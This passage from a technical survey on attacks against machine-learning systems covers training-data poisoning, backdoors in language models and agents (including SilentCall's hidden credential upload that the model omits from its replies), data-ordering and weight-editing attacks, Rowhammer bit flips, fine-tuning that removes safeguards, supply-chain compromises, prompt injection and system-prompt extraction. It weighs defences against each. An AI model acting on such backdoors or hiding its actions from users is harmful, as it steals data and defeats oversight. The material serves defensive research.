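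The other route required only a few minutes of control. Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy even after it is reverted. English Wikipedia made its copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order for almost a day. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. From the speed of past reversions, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of articles. They made no edits, and limits on rapid editing would probably have kept a real attacker well below that figure. Among the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2%.

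Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They looked at public comment sections instead, and estimated the chance that an attempt on a random web page would end in a poisoned training document:

*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

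In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. At these rates, about 0.13% of all pages would carry a poisoned comment into the corpus. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have comments. This is a manageable number for automated posting. Advertisements also put a stranger's words on other people's pages, but they failed because the text that crawlers extract does not include their content.

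The team simulated all this on stored pages and posted nothing. Their target of 250 pages comes from experiments in which poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 pages with one such comment each probably would not have the same effect.

### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report those experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption poisoning them would take proportionally more work.

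Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

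The measure of success was the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack did not succeed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. A plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned documents.

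If *n* poisoned documents average *ℓ* tokens each in a corpus of *D* tokens, their share is *s* = *nℓ*/*D*. With *ℓ* = 1,680, the two assumptions give very different results for the corpora of the smallest and largest models:

| | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed for a share of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

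An attacker whose documents must make up a fixed share of the corpus has to write about 22 times as many for the larger corpus. If 250 documents are enough for either corpus, the work is the same for both, and the larger one has more places to put them.

The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on poisoned text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and very little on their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work.

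These results do not show that 250 documents can plant any behaviour an attacker might want. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the behaviour to plant partly because they could measure it without further training, and gibberish is easy to learn and notice. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

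### Harmful actions and later training

Work from 2026 fills some of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

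With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the backdoor survived all the clean training. With the most effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The most effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that the trigger goes with the command. Imitation chats that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2%, perhaps because later training on real chats overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a learned fact.

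Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. With a different trigger and 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% when 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. Making a harmful action persist through later training therefore seems to require far more poison than producing gibberish, though the 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

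The number of poisoned examples required also varies in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make a hidden tool call. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. By contrast, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples. The "near-constant" number is thus constant as clean data grows, but it depends heavily on the behaviour being taught.

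*SilentCall* also found that, near the threshold, success depended on the random seed of the training run, and that the training loss did not indicate the outcome. An attacker who can write to the training data but cannot query the finished model would not know whether the attack had worked. Too much poison can also expose the backdoor, because the model needs enough clean examples to learn to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

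It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. All three sizes were trained on the same corpus, so the result shows an effect of model size but doesn't test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the corpus matters. Graf and colleagues got the opposite result for the milder goal of making a model favour one company over another, such as Airbus over Boeing. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept under 15%. The larger models had seen more poisoned text, because the share was fixed while the corpus grew. A preference between brands may be easier to train away than an exact command.

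Later training does not always weaken a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, can strengthen a backdoor that previously had almost no visible effect. Attackers can also tamper with later training directly. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning human feedback, specifically the comparisons between answers that developers use to learn what people prefer.

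For an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predicted clean text as the poisoned share ε grew. The increase in perplexity, relative to a clean model, roughly followed

Δ(ε) ≈ *C* · ε<sup>*a*</sup>

A simple argument gives *a* = 2. A small amount of poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and because the clean model is at a minimum of the loss, its error grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful information. Whatever the exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the corpus grows.

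### Who supplies the trigger

An attacker who has planted a backdoor usually still has to get the trigger into the model's input. An attacker who is a customer of the insurer could type it into the chat. To affect other customers' chats, the attacker would have to put it in something the assistant reads, such as a web page or an uploaded file.

An attacker doesn't need access to the input if the victim supplies the trigger. Hu and colleagues compared a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant, with file paths containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The success rate was 92.7% for the paths, including ones that never appeared in the poisoned documents, and 10.5% for the rare string. However, the triggers also appeared in different places, the paths in the user's own request and the rare string in background text attached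 to an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor* the trigger is the length of the input, so an ordinary user could set it off by sending enough text.

Some poisoning works without a trigger. For example, a model poisoned to favour one aircraft maker will do so for anyone who asks about aircraft.

### Changing only the order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker can damage a model without altering the content of a single example. Training programs process examples in small groups called batches and adjust the weights after each one. If *L*<sub>j</sub> is the model's error on batch *j* and η is the size of each adjustment, the weights after *N* batches are approximately

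θ<sub>N+1</sub> ≈ θ<sub>1</sub> − η Σ<sub>j</sub> ∇*L*<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>) + η<sup>2</sup> Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k&lt;j</sub> ∇<sup>2</sup>*L*<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>) ∇*L*<sub>k</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>)

The first sum is the same in any order, but the last term depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it. Training normally shuffles the data so that these effects do not build up in a harmful direction. The attack replaces the shuffle with an order that makes them build up in a harmful direction.

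On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained without interference classified 90.5% of test images correctly. Rearranging whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Sorting individual examples by how badly the model did on them, which changed which examples shared a batch, left the model little better than guessing. For a classifier of news articles, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect, but sorting individual examples lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points.

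Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor using only ordinary images. They selected images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of images containing the trigger. The best results averaged 91% success when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker relied on a surrogate model, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. With a different trigger, a pattern of nine white lines, the best result was 34%. This method repeats some examples and leaves out others, so the attacker needs more than the right to reorder the data.

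The attacker in these experiments has access to the storage system or the software that loads the data, and reads every batch before it reaches the model. Someone with that access could often alter the examples too. Changing only their order is useful when the developer checks the contents of the dataset but not the order in which the training program receives the examples. The experiments used small classifiers and do not establish how well the attack works on large language models.

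### Controls and their weaknesses

Each way of writing to a training set calls for its own control:

| What the attacker can do | Control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alter content after its collection | Compare it with a stored hash | Harmless changes fail the check too |
| Alter content just before a snapshot | Delay the snapshot or randomise its order | Some edits go unnoticed for longer |
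| Delete examples | Keep a signed list of all examples | The list omits anything removed before signing |
| Reorder examples | Record how the order was chosen | Somebody must check the batches actually used |
| Set false labels | Have several people label the same example | Misleading content can have a correct label |
| Add examples | Filter them and record their sources | Poison can be rare and look ordinary |

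A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted hashes at their suggestion. Checking downloaded files against their hashes stops the attack with expired domains but discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A hash that ignores such changes would let an attacker design poisoned images that pass the check. Hashes also don't protect against content that was already malicious when it was hashed.

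For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in a random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them from malicious edits timed to the copying. Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each copy and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. An attacker could still target articles that few people watch, or make edits that look reasonable to a human reader.

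Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers guard against reordering by being able to show where the randomness in their training came from. A record of the random seed is not enough if the loading software doesn't use it. *PoTS* (2025) proposes checking individual training steps against data the trainer committed to in advance, so that undeclared batches show up in the weights. Its experiments covered only models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

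Filtering is the main control on added text, but the least reliable. Methods that look for unusual examples work better when there is a lot of poison. One early method removes any example that lowers the model's accuracy, but a good backdoor doesn't lower it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters removed about 94% of pages with poisoned comments, but also about 93% of pages with the original comments. They were removing pages for poor quality, and the poison made little difference. Having another model rewrite the corpus, as some developers do, removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

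A provenance record shows where each example came from and who changed it, so a developer can prefer trusted sources and remove everything from a bad one. The record must distinguish the author of a passage from the owner of the page, because a respected newspaper's website may carry comments from strangers. Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean data and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

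## Reading and changing weights and training code

In the access matrix, the thief with the upload-only password has {write} under the deployed weights. A stranger who downloads the insurer's base model can change weights too, but not in the copy that serves customers. "Access to the weights" can mean any of four powers:

- Reading the deployed copy lets an attacker study and run the exact model that serves the victim's users.
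- Altering the deployed copy changes the answers that those users get.
- Altering one's own copy changes only the answers that the attacker gets.
- Publishing an altered copy changes the answers of anyone who adopts it.

An attacker can have one power without the others. For example, an attacker who publishes an altered model does not need access to the victim's server, because the victim installs the model voluntarily.

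### Reading the deployed copy

An attacker can steal weights without querying the model. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson) describes two such thefts from platforms where companies train and store models. In one, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login to Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, then downloads any models the data scientist could. In the other, the attacker takes over an engineer's workstation, copies the access tokens for Google's Vertex AI, and uses them to export a model to cloud storage and download it. Which models the attacker can steal depends on the employee's permissions, so a stolen login exposes more models at a company that lets every engineer export all of them.

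An attacker who has the weights can compute exact gradients. The insurer's damage classifier, for example, might take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An attacker who sees only confidence scores, and tests one number at a time, needs about 150,000 queries to estimate the gradient for one photograph. With the weights, the attacker can get the whole gradient from one standard calculation, which takes roughly as much computation as running the model three times.

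The attacker can also query the stolen copy as often as their hardware allows, with no rate limit and no record in the insurer's logs. They can spend months looking for an input that gets a forbidden answer, or for passages that the model memorised from customers' chats. If the insurer discovers the theft, it can cancel the login but cannot take back the copy. However, an input that works on the stolen weights may fail on the website unless the attacker also took the assistant's other components.

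### Altering one's own copy

Anyone with a copy of a model, stolen or freely available, can train it further. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for further training that removes a model's refusals or other safeguards. The attacker then has a model that answers forbidden questions, and no provider can monitor its use. The training changes only the attacker's copy, so the victim's service stays the same.

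An altered copy can still help with an attack on the original. Vassilev and colleagues mention methods of searching for prompts that make the original model answer like a copy fine-tuned to be toxic. The attacker then sends these prompts to the original as an ordinary customer.

### Fine-tuning interfaces

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, which is a restricted form of write access. The customer submits examples, and the provider runs the training and stores the result. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

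The provider can check both the training examples and the resulting model. On Azure, Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. The error message for rejected data lists the categories of harm, which helps honest customers but could show an attacker what to disguise.

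Screening examples one by one misses many attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports running a collection of attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset where the filter did flag examples, only 1% of the dataset was adversarial, and the filter missed all of it. The examples it flagged included a harmless passage about the meaning of death. Attackers can also encode the harmful examples. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack by Halawi and colleagues that first teaches the model a cipher. This takes a lot of extra training, and simple ciphers are easy to break, so providers may learn to spot the attack.

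The customer can query the fine-tuned model and often receives a record of the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the examples. The loss is useful to an attacker because it is low when the model already finds the desired answer likely. According to the survey, Labunets and colleagues used the reported losses to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model will read. Fine-tuning can also expose data used to train the original model. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that used a fine-tuning interface to extract personal information from the pretraining data of open-weight models.

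Fine-tuning through such an interface normally changes only the customer's own version, and other customers go on using the original. But the customer may have deployed that version. If the insurer had fine-tuned its assistant this way, a thief with the insurer's account key could submit new examples and, if the key also allowed it, change the insurer's service by switching the assistant to the resulting model.

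At least one large provider is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that active customers could start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. After that, they will no longer be able to change weights through this service, but they can still query their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

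### NIST's "model control"

Vassilev and colleagues define "model control" for predictive systems as taking control of the weights by inserting a trojan (a backdoor) or by sending malicious updates in federated learning. For generative systems, they define it as the ability to modify weights, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights".

In federated learning, many devices train one model together while keeping their data to themselves. In a typical round, a server sends the current weights θ to *n* clients. Each client *i* trains on its own data and returns a proposed change Δ<sub>i</sub>, and the server applies the average:

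θ′ = θ + (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Δ<sub>i</sub>

A malicious client controls only one of the *n* changes that the server averages, but if the server doesn't limit their size, the client can multiply its change by *n* so that the average contains it in full. The client normally cannot see the other clients' data, and their changes may partly undo its own.

The examples in the two definitions supply different powers:

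| Example of "model control" | Read the deployed copy | Alter the deployed copy | Alter one's own copy | Publish an altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own account on a fine-tuning interface | No | No | Yes, within the provider's limits | No, the provider keeps the weights |
| Open weights | Only if the victim uses them unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federated updates | Usually, at each round | Partly | Usually | If the client can export the weights |

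A threat model that grants an attacker "model control" therefore does not establish whether the victim's users are in danger. In neither of the generative examples can the attacker change a model that somebody else is already running. Harm can still result if someone misuses the altered copy or if others adopt it, but these two risks require different defences.

RAND's *Model Manipulation* goes further in combining powers by defining manipulation as altering, replacing or stealing a model, with the attacker "embedding malicious functionality" in it. But an attacker can steal a model without embedding anything in it, and a control that detects changes to a file will not detect that someone has copied it.

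### Publishing an altered copy

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studies an attacker who edits a finished model's weights directly, without poisoning its training data. The attacker can read and change a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, perhaps as a project maintainer or through a stolen publishing account. They cannot read the victim's private training data or prompts, or observe the model once the victim runs it.

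The method uses gradients to find small changes that make the model more likely to produce a chosen text after a trigger. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, changing about 0.0002% of them was enough to make the model produce a short marker word. That is roughly 5,600 numbers, and the run took 332 seconds. To see whether the model had otherwise changed, Tanveer compared its next-token probabilities *q*<sub>i</sub> with the original model's *p*<sub>i</sub>, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

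*D*(*p*, *q*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>)

This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On eight test prompts it averaged 0.000015, and both models ranked the same token first at every position. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed differed by 0.0566. Eight prompts are a small test, but a user who tried only a few ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the change.

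Phi-2 was the most favourable case for the attacker. Tanveer tried the attack on 18 checkpoints, ranging from 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters, though some runs were incomplete. Eight produced the exact marker in the main runs, two more after larger changes, and another with different triggers. Tanveer compared six of the altered models closely with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for drift. Phi-4-mini also produced the marker, but its perplexity on the test prompts rose from 33 to nearly 10,900, which any user would notice.

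The marker was also harmless. Tanveer's attempt to make Phi-2 write a tool request failed after 10,000 steps. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B wrote complete requests, but a request does nothing unless the surrounding software carries it out. The study shows that small edits can plant a hidden response and that some models can learn to request a tool this way, but it does not show a very small edit and a tool request in the same model.

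A publisher who trains the model can plant more complicated behaviour. The attacker in *SilentCall* controls the training data and the training method, but not the victim's prompts, computers or monitoring. *SilentCall* generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming tasks by issuing commands. It made two versions of each, one with a system date before 2026 and one with a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. It then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both versions.

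In tests with 1,000 requests dated 2026, the fine-tuned agents made the hidden upload at least 99.6% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% for earlier dates. None of their replies mentioned the upload when the models picked the most likely token at each step. The original model, shown the same upload in its context, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. The fine-tuned agents had learned this omission from the replies in their training data. The attacker also did not need to supply the trigger, because the victim's system provided the date. By contrast, Tanveer's triggers for one model included runs of tab characters, which someone would have to get into the input.

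Neither attacker controls whether anyone adopts the model, and what an adopter does next can affect the backdoor. Many users run compressed versions of models, with each weight rounded to fewer bits. When Tanveer simulated 8-bit rounding on Phi-2, the exact marker disappeared. But whoever compresses a popular model and republishes it could add a backdoor, and *SilentCall* points out that many local users run these versions.

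Publishing the weights also gives defenders read access to them. In *SilentCall*, raising the temperature to 2.0 made the poisoned agents attempt the upload on 2% to 4% of requests that lacked the trigger. Models trained only on the clean conversations never attempted it in 12,000 trials. A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. However, every upload used the same command, so the result does not show how well the monitor would catch uploads made with other commands.

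Inspecting the weights is less conclusive. Tanveer could clearly see the edits to Phi-2 by comparing it with a trusted original, but the same kind of check also flagged a harmless fine-tuned model. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without an original, labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so it could not clear any model for use. Tanveer had also developed the scanner's rules partly on the same models.

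### Changing bits in the deployed copy

An attacker who lacks permission to write to any file may still be able to alter the deployed copy of a model's weights. A running model's weights are stored in memory as bits, and repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, may let one program corrupt another's data on a shared machine.

In earlier attacks of this kind on language models, the attacker needed the victim's weights to choose which bits to flip. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, assume that the attacker knows only the architecture. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture and runs public test questions through it. The attack finds the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it, then scores each weight in that layer:

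*I*<sub>ij</sub> = |*W*<sub>ij</sub>| · ‖*A*<sub>j</sub>‖

Here *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight and ‖*A*<sub>j</sub>‖ is the overall size of the inputs it multiplies. A high score means the weight strongly influences the output. The attack flips the most significant bit of high-scoring weights. In a signed 8-bit format, for instance, this turns 5 into −123.

A few flips were enough to ruin a model. The table shows the results for 4-bit models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where guessing gives about 25%:

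| Model | Bits flipped | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% |

This attacker cannot read the victim's weights or data, and can write only by flipping individual bits. To steer the model toward one chosen answer, the attacker also needed to read test questions from the victim's task. With those questions, two bit flips gave a 100% success rate on the 8-bit version of Llama2-7B.

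The attacker needs more than "only the architecture". They must also run a program on the victim's machine or on one that shares its memory, find where the weights are stored, and flip exactly the right bits. Almalky and colleagues rely on earlier hardware research for all this and report no flips in real memory. They expect the same bit locations to work on fine-tuned versions, but report no test on a victim whose weights differed from the public model's. Their results show that flipping a few bits can disable a language model, but not how easily an outsider could flip them in a working service.

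### Training code, libraries and configuration

Altering the deployed weights changes one model, while altering the training code can affect every model it trains afterwards, but not the weights already in use. If the thief overwrote the insurer's weights file, the damage might last only until the next monthly retraining, provided the company started from a clean base model. Tampered training code would damage the new model each month. Reinstalling a clean library would stop further damage but would not repair the models the company had already trained.

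Vassilev and colleagues list "source code control" as a separate capability for attacks on predictive systems. It includes changing a third-party library or the random number generator, and an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor without access to the training data. Their list of capabilities for generative systems has no equivalent entry, although they discuss software suppliers elsewhere.

According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, attackers took over the publisher's account for PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library for training models, and released versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on 30 April 2026. The added code gathered developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages. In a notice reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC 2026 508*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, the library's developers said they were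 still investigating how the compromise happened and what the code did.

These attackers could write code that ran on other people's training computers. Such a program can often read the training data and copy the weights, and may be able to change both. Someone who can only replace numbers in a weights file has none of these abilities. However, Hawkins and Thompson warn that some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain programs as well as numbers, so anyone who can modify a file in one of these formats can also run code on the computers that load it. They cite more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that attackers had modified to give them remote control of any computer that loaded the model.

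A threat model also needs a separate entry for configuration files. A line in the insurer's settings might specify which base model to download before retraining. Anyone who could edit that line could substitute another model without write access to the original weights or the training program.

### Hashes, signatures and restricted storage

Hashes can protect weights files as well as datasets, but only if the expected hash comes from a source the attacker cannot change. Tanveer notes that a hash from the same untrusted source as the model shows only that the file is the one the source supplied.

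A digital signature avoids some of this difficulty. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed the file and that it has not changed since. The check does not test what the model or program does, so a malicious publisher like the one in *SilentCall* could sign a backdoored model with a genuine key.

Malicious code can also carry an honest publisher's signature. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a version that stole credentials. According to the Korean-language summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), the project's official release system signed and distributed it. Checking the signature would therefore have confirmed where the package came from without revealing that it was malicious.

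The attacker used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious LiteLLM release and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that the malicious code used Python's startup hooks to run whenever Python started. The release was available on the main Python package index for about two hours. People downloaded it about 49,000 times in that period, according to figures from the security company Wiz in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The company behind LiteLLM traced the attack to a key that it had accidentally exposed in May and never revoked.

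Hashes and signatures do not prevent theft, because copying a file does not change it. Restricted storage can help, especially if permission to use a model does not include permission to export it, and if replacing the deployed copy requires a second person's approval. The second approval adds little if an attacker can steal both people's credentials. None of these controls detects a bit that flips in memory after the server has checked and loaded the file. The operator would have to check the weights again while the model runs, or reload them from a clean file.

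People can only learn how a model behaves by testing it, and the tests may not reveal a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm that a model's outputs can do. For example, the insurer's refund tool could reject any payment request from the assistant that does not match an approved claim.

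## Reading and changing what a deployed model sees

An attacker who cannot change the insurer's weights may still be able to change what its claims assistant reads. A customer can add text to the assistant's run-time context by uploading a repair bill, and an engineer can do so by editing the system prompt. Either change can alter the assistant's answers immediately, without any training. The bill affects the answers only when the assistant retrieves it, whereas the system prompt is present in every conversation.

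### How software assembles the context

The program around a model, often called a harness, decides what the model receives and what happens to its output. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, describe an agent (a model that can act through tools) as a model plus a harness with two functions. One function, φ, builds the context, and the other, ψ, turns the model's output into an action. At step *t* of a task:

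*c*<sub>t</sub> = φ(τ<sub>t</sub>, *m*, *s*)

*y*<sub>t</sub> ∼ *M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*<sub>t</sub>)

*a*<sub>t</sub> = ψ(*y*<sub>t</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>, *m*, *s*)

Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is the context, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the model's output and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action. The history τ<sub>t</sub> contains the user's task and everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent's memory is *m*, and its installed skills, plugins and tool specifications are *s*. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with program code, for a particular kind of job.

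Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant about a late refund. The harness assembles the context, the model writes a request to the refund tool, and the harness runs the request and adds the tool's reply to the context for the next step. An attacker who can write to any source of the context may be able to insert text that the model will read. An attacker who can change φ controls the entire context, so a threat model needs a separate entry for the harness's code.

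The harness usually labels each part as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but the labels are only text in the same stream that the model reads. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, contrast this with conventional programs, which separate instructions from data with types, call boundaries and access checks. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above retrieved text, but this ranking is a learned tendency and can fail against attacks that the training did not cover.

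Prompt injection exploits this weakness by putting instructions into the context to make the model do something other than the task the operator or user set. The new task need not be harmful. If injected instructions make a model write a cheesecake recipe when it should summarise a book, that is also prompt injection. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) calls an injection direct if the instructions arrive in a user message, and indirect if they arrive in something the model retrieves or processes, such as an email. These terms refer to the channel, not the wording, and "direct" also has a second meaning in this field.

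The sources differ in who can write to them and how far a change spreads. The usual arrangement is as follows:

| Source | Who can write to it | Who can read it | How long a change lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff | Staff, and often users who extract it | Until someone reverts it | Every user of that assistant |
| User message | The user | The user, and staff who can see the logs | The rest of the conversation | That user, and the operator if the assistant acts on it |
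| Retrieved document | Staff, customers who upload files, authors of web pages | People with permission to open it | Until someone deletes or corrects it | Users whose questions retrieve it |
| Memory | The memory software, using conversations and files | The user, or everyone who shares the memory | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it | The user, or everyone who shares the memory |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | Anyone who installs the tool | Until an update or removal | Users of every agent with the tool |
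| Tool result | The tool, and anyone whose text it returns | The user, as far as the agent passes it on | The rest of the task | The user whose task called the tool |
| Installed skill | The skill's author | Anyone who installs it | Until an update or removal | Users of every agent with the skill |

### System prompts

Operators often treat system prompts as confidential, but users can frequently get a model to reveal them. Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, and told the models never to disclose it. An AI agent steered by a researcher obtained the code from 296 of them, or 86% after excluding 17 models that were unavailable or unsuitable for the test.

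A model was counted if it leaked the code at least once, so this figure shows how many models can leak, but not how often they do. The code had no stated purpose, and a model might be less likely to leak something labelled as a password. OpenRouter's catalogue includes many small and specialised models, but three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 also leaked the code.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, but by a looser standard. They counted an extraction as successful if different attempts produced similar descriptions of the prompt. Only one model, Grok, gave the actual text. For 68% of the models, the result was little more than the model's identity and general guidelines, such as being helpful and honest. A model might describe itself this way because of its training, whatever its system prompt contains. Where Zheng and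 colleagues knew the real prompt, consistency between attempts closely tracked accuracy, but they didn't have the real prompts for most of the commercial models.

An approximate version can be useful, depending on what the prompt contains. If the insurer's prompt tells the assistant to skip inspections for claims below a certain amount, a fraudster needs only that amount. But a fraudster couldn't use a password from the prompt without recovering every character.

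Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helps only a little. Zheng and colleagues tested four models with known prompts and scored how closely the extracted text matched the original in meaning. The average score was 0.719 without protection and 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. Describing the known kinds of attack in the prompt lowered it to 0.587. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the score. Serpa and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep secrets out of system prompts.

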